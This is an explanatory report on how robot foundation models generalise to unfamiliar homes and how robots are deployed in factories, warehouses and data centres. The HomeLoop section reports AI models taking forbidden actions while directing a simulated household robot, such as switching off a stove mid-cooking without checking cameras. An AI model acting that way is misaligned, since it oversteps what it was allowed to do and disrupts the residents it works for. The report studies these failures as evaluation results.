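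It is also unclear how many of robots' shortcomings more data could fix, even in principle. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, finds no clear account yet of which ones it would fix and which will still require engineering work on each particular robot. If the second group is large, every new robot will need some of that work, however much data earlier robots have recorded.

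The camps may differ less in practice than their debate suggests, because both need robots in service. If a model like GEN-1 becomes reliable enough to sell without engineered modules, robots running it can start collecting data from customers straight away, in whatever jobs they can handle. If it doesn't, the data will come first from parcels, taxis and other narrow jobs, and robots will have to expand from those one related skill at a time. That route is slower, especially for homes, because the early fleets would work in places very unlike them.

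## Working in places the robot has never seen

A parcel sorter's years of experience help a household robot only if skills learned in one place still work in another. Homes are a severe test because their layouts, furniture and belongings differ and nobody has arranged them for a machine. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which announced a model meant to work in unfamiliar homes, called this kind of generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Software AI has an easier version of the problem. A coding agent often works on a project it has never seen, but it reads a given line of code as the same characters on any computer, whereas a robot's view of a mug changes with the angle.

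### Why skills don't carry over

A policy is the trained network that controls a robot. Its inputs don't include the height of the table or the position of the camera. If the camera stood in one place for every demonstration, a cup at a given point in the image was always at the same point on the table, and the network can do well in training by relying on that match. If someone then moves the camera a few inches, the arm reaches for a spot beside the cup. If the policy has learned to close the gripper at one height, the gripper hits a higher table. A failed grasp can also lead to further mistakes, because it can leave the arm and the cup in positions that no demonstration included.

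The wording of an instruction causes a different kind of failure. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) gave π0.5 different instructions for the same scene. The arm made almost the same movement whether they asked for the vegetarian item, the dangerous one or everything except the cup.

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that, in earlier benchmarks, policies usually performed better with new lighting or a new background than with a new camera angle or new starting positions. That makes sense, since lighting changes how a mug looks but not where the hand has to go. They varied three factors on a real robot, in 2,331 trials across three tasks. They used 121 possible object positions on the table, three table heights an inch apart, and three camera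 positions. That makes up to 1,089 combinations per task, whereas researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task.

To get by with fewer trials, Liao and colleagues fitted statistical models that predict the robot's score at settings nobody has tried, and used them to choose the most informative next trial. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 of them compared with choosing at random. One of the models assumes that the scores at two settings have a correlation of

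exp(−Σ (Δᵢ / ℓᵢ)²)

where Δᵢ is the difference between the settings in factor i, and ℓᵢ is a length scale that the model estimates from the trials. A short length scale means that small changes in that factor matter a lot. If one factor differs by one length scale, the correlation is 0.37. If three factors each differ by that much, it is 0.05, and success at the first setting is almost no evidence about the second. Another family's kitchen changes all three factors, along with the cupboards, the crockery and much else. For a robot to work there, its training has to make the length scales much longer.

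### Practice in a hundred homes

Physical Intelligence tried to prepare robots for unfamiliar places by training their model on varied data. The training data, described in *π0.5* (2025), included about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. The company added recordings from fixed arms in other homes, laboratory data, and pictures and text from the web. Given a command such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model first produces a smaller step in words, such as "pick up the cup", and then the movements for that step. It has no separate path planner or collision check.

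Physical Intelligence then tested the robots in three real homes that weren't in the training data. The robots put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, with ten trials per task. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The company reported consistent success in each home, but its score is roughly the share of steps completed. A robot that gets half the dishes into the sink earns about 50%, though a householder would probably count that as a failure.

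Physical Intelligence ran a second experiment to find out how many homes the robot needs to practise in. It trained versions of the model on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, holding the number of distinct examples constant, and tested them on four chores in mock rooms. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. A comparison model trained on data from the test rooms themselves did only about as well as the 104-location model, so for these chores, practice in the test rooms added little once the robot had practised in 104 other locations.

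That is encouraging, because developers can afford to collect data in a hundred homes. But a robot that matches the comparison model may still not do the chores reliably. Models trained without the rest of the data did much worse, even when their training included data from the test rooms. When the robot had to pick out a named object, adding training locations improved its performance faster for familiar kinds of object than for unfamiliar ones.

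*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model from the same company. Its best-known results concern new robots and new tasks. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, although the company had no folding data for that robot. Physical Intelligence says experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with the same robot.

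The model was far less capable when it had to work out the steps of a new job. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer in 5% of attempts on its own and 95% when a person guided it. It also couldn't make toast from start to finish on a single command. The air fryer wasn't entirely new to the model, because the training data had two recordings of a robot closing one, and The Decoder found another in which an arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence concedes that its dataset is so large that it can hardly tell which tasks are truly new.

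In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Developers upload their own recordings and fine-tune a model on them. The company says this takes less data than before, but developers evidently still need some.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes and no partial credit

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published a larger and stricter test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技). Its Figure 03 robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, had to tidy the living room, fold towels and make a bed. The robot had trained on these three chores in other places, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it.

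Figure set the rules before testing began, and Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) lists them. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. It had three minutes to fold a towel with the corners within an inch of each other. To make the bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third and leave the cover smooth. A run counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete the whole chore or if a person stepped in for safety. Figure used one fixed version of the network per chore and adjusted nothing between homes.

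The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. An otherwise identical network without the pretraining on Figure's recordings of people completed about 9%. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed data from the places where the robot would work, so the new result is a real advance if it holds up. The results come from the company itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent reviewers have checked them.

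Figure also released about four hours of video. In one clip the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again without help. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

Suppose that the robot tidied a room successfully 56% of the time, the overall rate, and was equally likely to fail on each of 14 toys. It would then fail on about one toy in 25. If a useful robot must tidy the whole room 99% of the time, it can fail on only about one toy in 1,400. That failure rate is about 56 times lower, or just under six halvings. If the rate fell as fast as software AI's failure rate does on a fixed task, this would take a little over two years. At the rate of Tesla's driving system, it would take nearly ten. Both figures are capability lags for one easy chore, and they hold only if the remaining failures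 are no harder to fix than the earlier ones.

### Simulated tests by other researchers

Robot companies choose which tasks to show, so tests by others are valuable. Most of these tests take place in simulation. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at NVIDIA, presents 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks called RoboLab-120. The team tested policies trained only on real recordings, so no policy could do well by memorising the simulator.

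π0.5 did best and still succeeded only 28.0% of the time. Its predecessor, π0, managed 5.0%, and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 managed 7.2%, so the testers at least weren't flattering their employer. Even on tasks that Yang and colleagues class as simple, π0.5 reached just 29.7%. Robots grabbed the wrong object, dropped things short of the bin or waved an arm about without touching anything. Some runs that counted as successes included the same errors, because a robot can pick up an orange by mistake and still finish the job.

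The simulated images may themselves have caused failures in policies trained only on real ones. Yang and colleagues report that results on RoboLab-120 correlate with those on real-world benchmarks. This correlation supports using RoboLab-120 to rank policies, but it doesn't establish that π0.5 would fail 72% of the time on similar tasks in a real kitchen.

Simulated tests can also measure how much unfamiliar surroundings reduce a robot's success rate. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, describes 44 simulated tasks in which the company varied the lighting, the table, the objects and sometimes the camera and gripper. It tested four policies after further training on simulated demonstrations. The best policy succeeded in 53.9% of trials under conditions like those in its training and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones, a drop of more than a third, even though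 it had practised these kinds of task. When the company checked its simulator against real robots, it found a correlation of 0.84 between the simulated and real scores.

### A general AI model in charge of the robot

The air-fryer robot did well when a person supplied the steps. Galanti, Shah and Dao tested whether a general AI model can supply them instead. Their system, Pigey, uses such a model to direct existing robot skills, with no new robot training. They used Claude Opus 4.7 for the tests on a real robot arm.

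The model uses camera images to choose one action at a time. It can look again, pick up or put down an object using a conventional grasp planner, give π0.5 a short instruction, or declare the job done. After each grasp, a sensor shows whether the gripper has closed on anything, and the model checks a new image. If the grasp failed, the model tries once more and then switches to the other method. When the system was asked to put a doll in a basket and no doll was in sight, it lifted a box, found the doll underneath and finished the job.

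Galanti and colleagues compared Pigey with each skill on its own across 30 tabletop tasks. There were four tasks of each type, except long memory, which had two.

| Type of task | Pigey | π0.5 alone | Grasp planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Spatial reasoning | 100% | 20% | 75% |
| Conditional logic | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| World knowledge | 100% | 0% | 90% |
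| Several steps | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Long memory | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery from errors | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Obstacles and safety | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | 97.3% | 16.7% | 48.7% |

Each task had only five trials. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%, so the results for single tasks mean little. The overall difference is too large to be luck, since Pigey failed in four of 150 trials and π0.5 failed in 125.

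The comparison with π0.5 still overstates how much the general model helped, because Pigey also had the grasp planner. That planner has its own AI model for matching words to objects, and without Pigey the planner scored at least 90% on world knowledge and conditional logic. The general model made the biggest difference on jobs with several steps, obstacles, mishaps or things to remember.

Galanti and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck on tasks like these is understanding and organising the job, and that robots can already make the necessary movements. This holds for their table, where π0.5 succeeded in 95% of simple pick-and-place trials, each with one object and one place to put it. On RoboLab's simple tasks, a π0.5 trained on the same kind of real recordings succeeded less than a third as often. It isn't clear how much of that difference comes from RoboLab's more cluttered scenes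 and how much from its simulated images.

Another simulated test, LIBERO-PRO, is less favourable to their conclusion. It changes the objects, their positions and the goals of tasks that the policy has trained on, and requires little reasoning. Pigey raised π0.5's average success on it from 12.8% to 53.3%, but nearly half the attempts still failed, even with a leading AI model in charge. Galanti and colleagues accept that the underlying skills limit performance, and that calling a large model at every step adds delay and cost.

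Progress in software AI can quickly shorten one part of the lag, because developers can install a better general model in the same robot as soon as it is released. A better model helps less when the gripper keeps missing objects.

### Judgement in an unfamiliar house

Robots in homes must also make decisions that have nothing to do with grasping. A smoke alarm may mean a pan is about to catch fire, a pan is already on fire, someone is frying food, or the sensor is faulty. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated house built around such ambiguities. An AI model directs a robot and can also read sensors, look through house cameras and switch off the stove or the water. Older household simulations such as BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 everyday activities, have no networked devices.

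The simulator handles walking and grasping, so the 20 tasks test almost nothing but judgement. OpenAI's Astra, the best of six models, scored 61.9%. Of the 122 failed runs across all models, 42 included a forbidden action and 16 lacked a required one. When the smoke alarm went off, Astra switched off the stove within about half a second, before looking through any camera. It did this both when the kitchen was on fire and when a resident was making dinner. No model locked the house after the resident left.

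ElMallah and colleagues then ran one model, Gemma 4 31B, in ten more simulated homes. They tested 174 combinations of home and task, all of which a scripted program could complete. Gemma succeeded in 42.0% of them, compared with 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the main house. It had never taken a forbidden action in its main run, but it did so in 15 runs in the other homes. In seven of the eight homes where a resident was cooking, it turned the stove off.

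The team designed the main house by hand and generated the others from real Swiss floor plans, so the main house may be easier. Gemma hadn't trained there, so the drop can't be due to memorising it. The 60.3% also comes from one run of each task, weighted to match the other homes, so a lucky success could count several times. But of the 11 tasks Gemma passed in the main house, it failed nine in at least one other home. Whatever the reason for the drop, a developer who had tested only in the main house would have overestimated Gemma's performance by more than the difference between many competing models.

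### What home robots do for their owners

Companies now selling household robots rely partly on people to handle unfamiliar jobs. 1X, a maker of humanoids, is taking orders for its NEO robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned its first US deliveries for 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that NEO comes with basic autonomy, and that owners can book an expert to supervise it remotely on tasks that are complicated or new to it. These are the situations in which policies tend to fail. Remote supervision raises questions about when an operator can see into the home and what the robot records.

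Assuming an operator costs $20 an hour, 25 hours of remote supervision a month would use up the whole subscription. The company therefore needs the robot to do most of the work unaided, or it needs customers who want little done. Figure 03 did its three chores without remote help, but it is further from the market. Gulf News describes the system as a research milestone, not a product on sale.

One kind of household robot, the vacuum cleaner, did succeed, and it came into widespread use in homes about 20 years before AI chatbots. iRobot launched its Roomba in 2002. The company's co-founder Rodney Brooks says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that it has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

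A robot vacuum can work in homes it has never seen because nearly all its mistakes are harmless or easily fixed. It never has to grasp anything, and it is light and slow enough to bump into a chair leg without doing damage. It can clean a missed patch on the next run, so if it misses a random tenth of the floor each time, only 1% is missed twice in a row. Its owner can quickly pick up stray cables and free it when it gets stuck. A robot that drops a tenth of the glasses it unloads from a dishwasher can't make up for that on the next run.

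Jobs like that are rare, and success at one doesn't lead directly to success at another. Tens of millions of robots have been navigating living rooms for years, but none of that experience teaches a robot how to pick up a sock.

### Has anyone shown a robot that can get around almost any home?

Brooks thinks that even moving around is still an unsolved problem. In July 2026, reviewing predictions he made in 2018, he wrote that no lab had demonstrated a robot that could navigate the steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture in almost any US home. He dismissed the homes in videos of humanoid robots as film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around.

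Figure had already claimed in *Project Go-Big* that its robots could navigate cluttered real places after training only on first-person video of people. Its test in 30 rented homes, two months after Brooks wrote, is much better evidence and considerably weakens the film-set objection. The homes had their own sofas and beds, staff scattered toys on the floor, and the robot had to squeeze through narrow spaces to make the beds.

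Figure's results don't disprove the rest of Brooks's claim. None of the three chores requires stairs, and a robot can make a bed without navigating a whole house while a family lives in it. The results also don't separate failures in moving from failures in handling, so the 183 failed attempts could be mostly blocked paths or mostly badly folded towels. And 30 homes in one region are too few to show that the robot could get around almost all American homes. Even if it had got around all 30, it might still fail in as many as a tenth of all homes.

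If "almost any" means 95% of homes, a company could support the claim by testing a robot in 59 randomly chosen homes, stairs and residents included, without a failure. Figure has already rented about half that many homes.

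## How factories, warehouses and data centres make the work easier

Figure took its robot into 30 homes and left them mostly as they were. Factory engineers instead change the workplace until a simple robot can do the job. General Motors did this in 1961, when it put the first industrial arm, the Unimate, to work at a plant in New Jersey. The arm lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. It had no camera and moved through a list of stored positions, which was enough because every casting came out in the same place.

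### What the arrangement replaces

In the trials by Liao and colleagues, a robot arm faced up to 1,089 combinations of object position, table height and camera position. A factory can cut these to one by holding the part in a frame called a fixture and bolting the table, camera and arm in place. Engineers can then rehearse that one case thousands of times before production starts.

In a factory, lamps and hoods keep the light steady, so a part looks the same to the camera day and night. The factory orders parts made to a drawing, so the software can store the exact shape and weight of each one. A fence keeps people out, so the robot doesn't need to recognise them or predict where they will walk. Someone on the shift deals with the remaining problems, such as a bent part or a jammed feeder.

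The robot itself can then be quite limited. In ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?*, Paul Miller, an analyst at Forrester, says that most automation in factories and logistics isn't autonomous. Either a person steers the machine, or it follows a program that it can deviate from little or not at all. Warehouses are less tightly controlled than factory cells, but they change slowly and have set routes and clear safety rules. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, told ITPro that the main constraint was how well robots connect to the software that runs a site, rather than their intelligence. She was talking about sites already arranged so that robots need much less intelligence.

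### One bottle in a picking cell

In a picking cell, a robot arm moves items from storage bins into customers' orders. Designs differ, but this is how a bottle of shampoo would typically go through one.

When the bottle reaches the warehouse, a worker scans its barcode and puts it in a bin with others of the same kind. The warehouse already has the bottle's size and weight on file. When a customer orders it, a conveyor or mobile robot brings the bin to a marked spot under a fixed camera. The robot arm then only has to find a place for its suction cup, without searching for the bottle or identifying it.

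A neural network picks out the visible surfaces where the arm's suction cup is likely to seal. The arm tries the best one, and a pressure sensor shows whether the cup has gripped. If it has, the arm carries the bottle past a barcode reader and drops it into the order's box. A scale under the box checks that the weight has gone up by only one bottle, in case the arm picked up two. If the cup can't grip after a few tries, the software sends the bin to a person and the arm starts on the next order.

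Epoch's capability review put this kind of picking at over 99% reliability. Suppose the cell makes 600 picks an hour and fails on 1% of them. If a person takes 30 seconds to sort out each failure, the cell needs three minutes of human work an hour, and someone who spends half of every hour on failures can look after ten cells. With a 10% failure rate, the same person could look after only one. The warehouse can make money from a robot that fails six times an hour because help is a few steps away and costs little. A household with one robot has no such helper to share with other households.

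People also do much of the handling before and after the robot does its part. Miller's example of useful automation is a mobile robot that one worker loads in the warehouse and another unloads at an assembly station. DHL announced in June 2024 that it had passed 500 million picks with mobile robots from Locus Robotics, at 35 sites. Those robots carry the bins, while people take the items off the shelves.

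### Sixty-five years of arranged work

Factories had 5 million industrial robots by the end of 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which means annual installations would grow by around 7 to 8% a year. It counts AI among the reasons for growth but forecasts no sudden jump.

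Robots in controlled settings are decades ahead of software AI in deployment. The Unimate started work 61 years before ChatGPT came out. But even in manufacturing, arranging the workplace to suit robots has led to only limited use of them. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has the most, with 1,066, or about one robot for every nine employees.

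Amazon's warehouses automated carrying goods before grasping them. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose flat robots drive over a grid of markers on a floor closed to people. A robot slides under a set of shelves and carries it to a worker at the edge of the floor, who takes out the item, so the robot doesn't have to grasp it. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in mid-2025.

An arm that could reach into the shelves took much longer. In May 2025 Amazon presented Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about three quarters of the types of item in its warehouses and would leave the rest to people. Vulcan was then working at two sites, a far smaller scale than that of the shelf-carriers. Manipulation therefore trailed navigation by about 13 years even in buildings that Amazon designs itself.

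Mobile machines are also the most common robots outside manufacturing. Almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics.

### Humanoids on the factory floor

Most of these machines can do one job or a small set of jobs. A robot that can learn many tasks is a closer counterpart to a general AI model, and humanoid manufacturers are trying to sell such robots to factories. The best-documented case is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's second-generation robot, Figure 02, returned there for an 11-month pilot after a trial of several weeks that the BMW Group called successful.

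The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three on a fixture, where conventional arms welded them. It had to place them to within 5 millimetres. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports over 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) says there were two robots.

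At three parts per load, the robot completed 30,000 loads, or 24 an hour. That is one every 150 seconds, while BMW's line required a cycle of 84 seconds. The published totals therefore aren't evidence that the robot kept up, though it may still have been fast enough, because the running time may include waiting for the line.

It is even less clear how much human help the robots needed. Figure published its targets, which were more than 99% of loads correct in each shift and no interventions, but not the rates it achieved. At exactly 99%, a robot that makes 24 loads an hour would get one wrong about every four hours. BMW's spokesperson said in Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* that the pilot had shown that humanoids can do precise, repeatable work safely, but also gave no error rate.

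BMWBLOG's *BMW Deploys Humanoid Robots in Europe for the First Time* (2026) describes ten-hour shifts every weekday for ten months, which would total more than 2,000 hours. The 1,250 hours fit better with Figure's own phrase, "six months of daily runtime". The BMW Group says the plant builds more than 1,500 vehicles a day and has over 2,000 conventional robots in its body shop. The humanoids loaded three parts per car, for about as many cars as the plant builds in 20 days.

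BMW found that the move from the laboratory to the production line went faster than it expected, and that movements the robot had learned in controlled conditions carried over well. This is probably because Figure could practise with the same kind of fixture and parts, whereas it can't build a copy of each customer's kitchen.

BMW's next robot jobs are similar in size. The company plans to use the newer Figure 03 in Spartanburg to put parts in the order the assembly line needs them (sequencing). In Leipzig, it is trying Hexagon Robotics' AEON robot on battery assembly and component manufacturing. It plans to have two AEON robots working in production by the end of 2026, according to BMWBLOG's *Inside BMW's Humanoid Robot Reveal* (2026).

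Boston Dynamics, which belongs to Hyundai, is on a slower timetable with its Atlas humanoid. Its chief executive, Robert Playter, said on a panel moderated by McKinsey in January 2026 that the company was beginning tests with Hyundai and expected more advanced pilots in 2027 and factory deployments around 2028. Hyundai plans to start Atlas on sequencing parts and move it to assembly about two years later. Atlas therefore has no record of factory hours or output to judge yet.

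Playter added that companies often take two or three years to get used to robots before they want more of them. This delay is part of the deployment lag, and faster progress in AI does little to shorten it.

China has more humanoids in factories but less public evidence about what they achieve. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports groups of AgiBot's G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. It also mentions a successful test by Galbot, another Chinese robot manufacturer, at the battery maker CATL. Counterpoint gives no running hours, output or number of interventions for any of these sites, so the deployments are reported but not verified.

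### Where most humanoids go

Most humanoids don't go to factories. Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, and more than 60% were for entertainment and performance or for data production and research. About 19% were for service and guidance, such as working in shops. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. At the 2025 rate, factories would install about 300,000 conventional robots in six months.

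TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports a very different breakdown for the same period, with 19,100 shipments and more than 70% of them for "industrial and commercial applications". The totals are close, so the difference probably comes from how each source classifies the robots' uses. A dancing robot that a shopping centre rents for the weekend is entertainment in one count and could well be commercial in the other. Counterpoint's categories are more useful here because they are narrower and describe the work in more detail.

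It is also hard to tell how quickly the mix is changing. IDC (2026) estimated that more than 85% of deployments in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Adding Counterpoint's service and guidance share to its 60% gives about 80% for early 2026. That would be a small shift towards industrial work, but the two sources' categories may not match.

A robot that has been sold may not be doing productive work. The IFR's first count of humanoids found about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use in 2025. Bieller said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that many of these weren't doing productive work, and that carmakers' pilots used single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant. In China, many of the 2025 orders came from state-owned enterprises, for use in places such as power plants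 and data centres or for entertainment, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Fortune (2026). State buyers may have reasons to order a humanoid besides the work it does.

### Inside data centres

A data centre seems an easy place for a robot to work because its floors are flat, its racks come in standard sizes, few people walk about, and the owner controls the design. But the firmest figures in Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) are for work done before the building opens.

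A server hall needs thousands of accurately placed holes in its concrete floor to anchor the racks and the supports for pipes and cables. The toolmaker DEWALT and August Robotics developed a team of robots to drill them and piloted it with a large cloud company. They report that the robots drilled more than 90,000 holes with 99.97% accuracy in position and depth, which would leave about 27 bad ones, and saved roughly 80 weeks across ten projects. These are the sellers' own figures. The job suits a robot very well because it repeats the same action at positions already stored in a computer.

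In a running data centre, robots with cameras and heat sensors can follow fixed routes to look for leaks, measure the temperature between racks and check security alarms. A remote operator can also use one to press a button or open a door. Data Center Frontier considers these the most likely near-term uses, but in its January 2026 roadmap it expects inspection and patrol robots to arrive in live buildings in 12 to 24 months, so patrols would become normal in 2027 at the earliest.

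Robots will start handling equipment later, at 24 to 48 months, beginning with simple tasks. Cabling is difficult because the cables are stiff and crowded, and a small slip can cause an outage. Swapping a failed component is feasible in racks designed for robots, but much harder where the equipment comes from several manufacturers. For now, people do most of this work on the machines that run software AI.

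Data centres have routinely used one kind of robot, the tape library, since the 1980s. It is a large cabinet of magnetic tapes in which a small arm reads a cartridge's barcode, takes the cartridge from its slot and puts it into a drive. The arm's work is much more like the Unimate's than a technician's, because every cartridge has the same shape, every slot has a fixed address, and nobody reaches inside while the arm is moving.

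Owners could make the rest of the building more like that cabinet, with visual markers, consistent racks, good lighting and room for a robot to turn. Data Center Frontier expects this to take years, and it's easier in new buildings. Once owners do this, robots could start replacing parts there without first becoming as adaptable as a person. The lag for data-centre work therefore depends partly on how soon owners make these changes, as well as on robots' skills.

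### Why switching off a walking robot isn't safe

Arranged workplaces also give engineers a well-tested way to keep people safe. ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot as sold, and the other covers the finished installation, including the fences, sensors and controls around the robot. The 2025 edition added limits on force and pressure for robots that share space with people.

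Much of this relies on the fact that an ordinary arm becomes safe when it stops. If someone breaks a light beam, the controller halts the arm and brakes lock its joints, so it stays where it is even without power. To decide how far from the arm the beam should be, engineers use a formula of this kind:

S = K·T + C

Here K is a person's walking speed, taken as 1.6 metres a second, T is the time the system takes to stop, and C allows for how far someone can reach past the beam before it reacts. If the arm stops in half a second and C is 0.85 metres, the beam has to be at least 1.65 metres away.

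A walking robot has no such resting state. It stays up only because its motors move its feet and body many times a second to correct its balance. If the power fails, it topples over if its joints lock, or collapses if they go limp.

Treating the robot as a uniform pole of height h gives a rough idea of the danger. A small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every

τ = √(2h / 3g)

seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, τ is about a third of a second. If it leans by two degrees when the power goes, it reaches the floor in roughly a second and a half, and its head lands at √(3gh), or about 25 kilometres an hour. At 70 kilograms, that could badly hurt someone who was kneeling beside it.

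If the robot instead sits or kneels before it switches off, the emergency stop depends on the battery, sensors, motors and balance software all working, even though one of them may be the reason for stopping. Manufacturers would have to show that the robot can get down safely after each likely fault, from any posture and perhaps while holding something heavy. The problem is worse for stronger robots because, as Hindustan Times notes, a robot strong enough for hard physical labour is probably also a hazard to people nearby.

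An ISO committee is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively balance on legs or wheels. In the meantime, a factory can fence off its humanoids or choose robots with a base wide enough to keep them upright without power. A fence is hardly practical in a home, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover homes.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers machines wherever people use them. Manufacturers can certify most machinery themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a balance network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. If it does, humanoids with learned safety functions will need outside approval in Europe, which would make their deployment lag further behind that of software AI.

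### Competing with cheaper machines

Whatever makes a place easier for a general robot also makes it easier for a simpler one. When parts arrive in fixed positions and the floor is flat, a factory has little reason to pay for legs, fingers and a large neural network. Hexagon, for example, tested several ways of moving for its AEON robot and chose wheels, because factory floors are very even and wheels use less energy and go faster. BMW presents humanoids as a complement to its existing automation.

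The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says humanoids will have to match conventional automation on cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs. Humanoids also cost more to buy. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) gives the market value of industrial robot installations as $16.7 billion, or about $30,000 for each of the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024. A capable Chinese humanoid costs around $50,000.

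A general robot's advantage is that it should cost less to move to a new job. Suppose a factory needs r general robots at price G to match one fixed machine at price F. Each new product costs e to teach to the general robots, and E to engineer for the fixed machine. The general robots are then cheaper if the number of products n, counting the first, is larger than

(r·G − F) / (E − e)

At the two prices above, with E at $60,000 and e at $10,000, the answer is 1.4 if it takes two humanoids to match one arm, so the humanoids pay off with the second product. If it takes four because they are slow or often need help, the answer is 3.4, and they pay off only with the fourth. The set-up costs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out energy, repairs and stopped production, but it shows why speed and reliability matter more than a few thousand dollars off the price.

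The objection is therefore strong for work that stays the same for years. Car bodies often stay the same that long, and BMW's 2,000 conventional robots are in its body shop. The objection is weaker in consumer electronics, where products change often. AgiBot's robots at Longcheer may be a good test of this if anyone publishes their results. Even in electronics, a supplier has to persuade a cautious customer, and Bieller points out that a failure that stops production can have enormous consequences for the company that sold the robot.

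General-purpose robots have their best chance in factory jobs that engineers have never managed to make predictable enough for conventional robots. Mikell Taylor, director of robotics strategy at General Motors, said on the McKinsey panel that body and paint shops are heavily automated, while final assembly is still largely manual. Installing a wire harness, for example, means threading a floppy bundle of cables through a car, and the job varies slightly between models. No fixture can hold the whole bundle still, so a robot faces some of the same difficulties as in a kitchen, although it has a parts list and doesn't have to work around children. Taylor said advanced AI was beginning to address such jobs, but that some of the newer AI in robots "still has a long way to go" before it is ready for a car plant.

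## From working once to working every day

A car plant needs a robot that works every shift for years. Making a robot that can do a task once is much easier than making one that can do it hundreds of times a day, according to The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026, reprinted by Hindustan Times). Repeating the task is harder still in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. Software AI also has to be reliable, but it doesn't wear out the way a robot does.

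### What a demonstration proves

A single success rules out very little, because even a robot with a 5% success rate will sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in 100 tries, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't yet do. A person may also be controlling the robot. Chris Matthieu, a vice-president at the camera maker RealSense, said in Mediafax's *Roboții prepară cocktailuri și aleargă la maraton* that most humanoids people see are remote-controlled or have very specific routes and tasks.

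A year of service is a much harder test. A robot that makes 200 movements an hour, such as picking up a part or setting it down, makes 400,000 in 250 eight-hour days.

| Success rate per action | Failures per day | Failures per year | Chance of a day without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16 | 4,000 | About one in 10 million |
| 99.9% | 1.6 | 400 | 20% |
| 99.99% | 0.16 | 40 | 85% |
| 99.999% | 0.016 | 4 | 98% |

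Engineers count these levels in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three.

Digit probably has one of the longest commercial records of any humanoid robot. It has two legs and gripper-like hands, and is made by Agility Robotics in Oregon. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes how it lifts plastic containers called totes off mobile robots and onto conveyors at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. The pilot began in late 2023 and became a commercial agreement in June 2024. According to The Robot Report, Agility claims more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, equivalent to more than seven years of continuous running.

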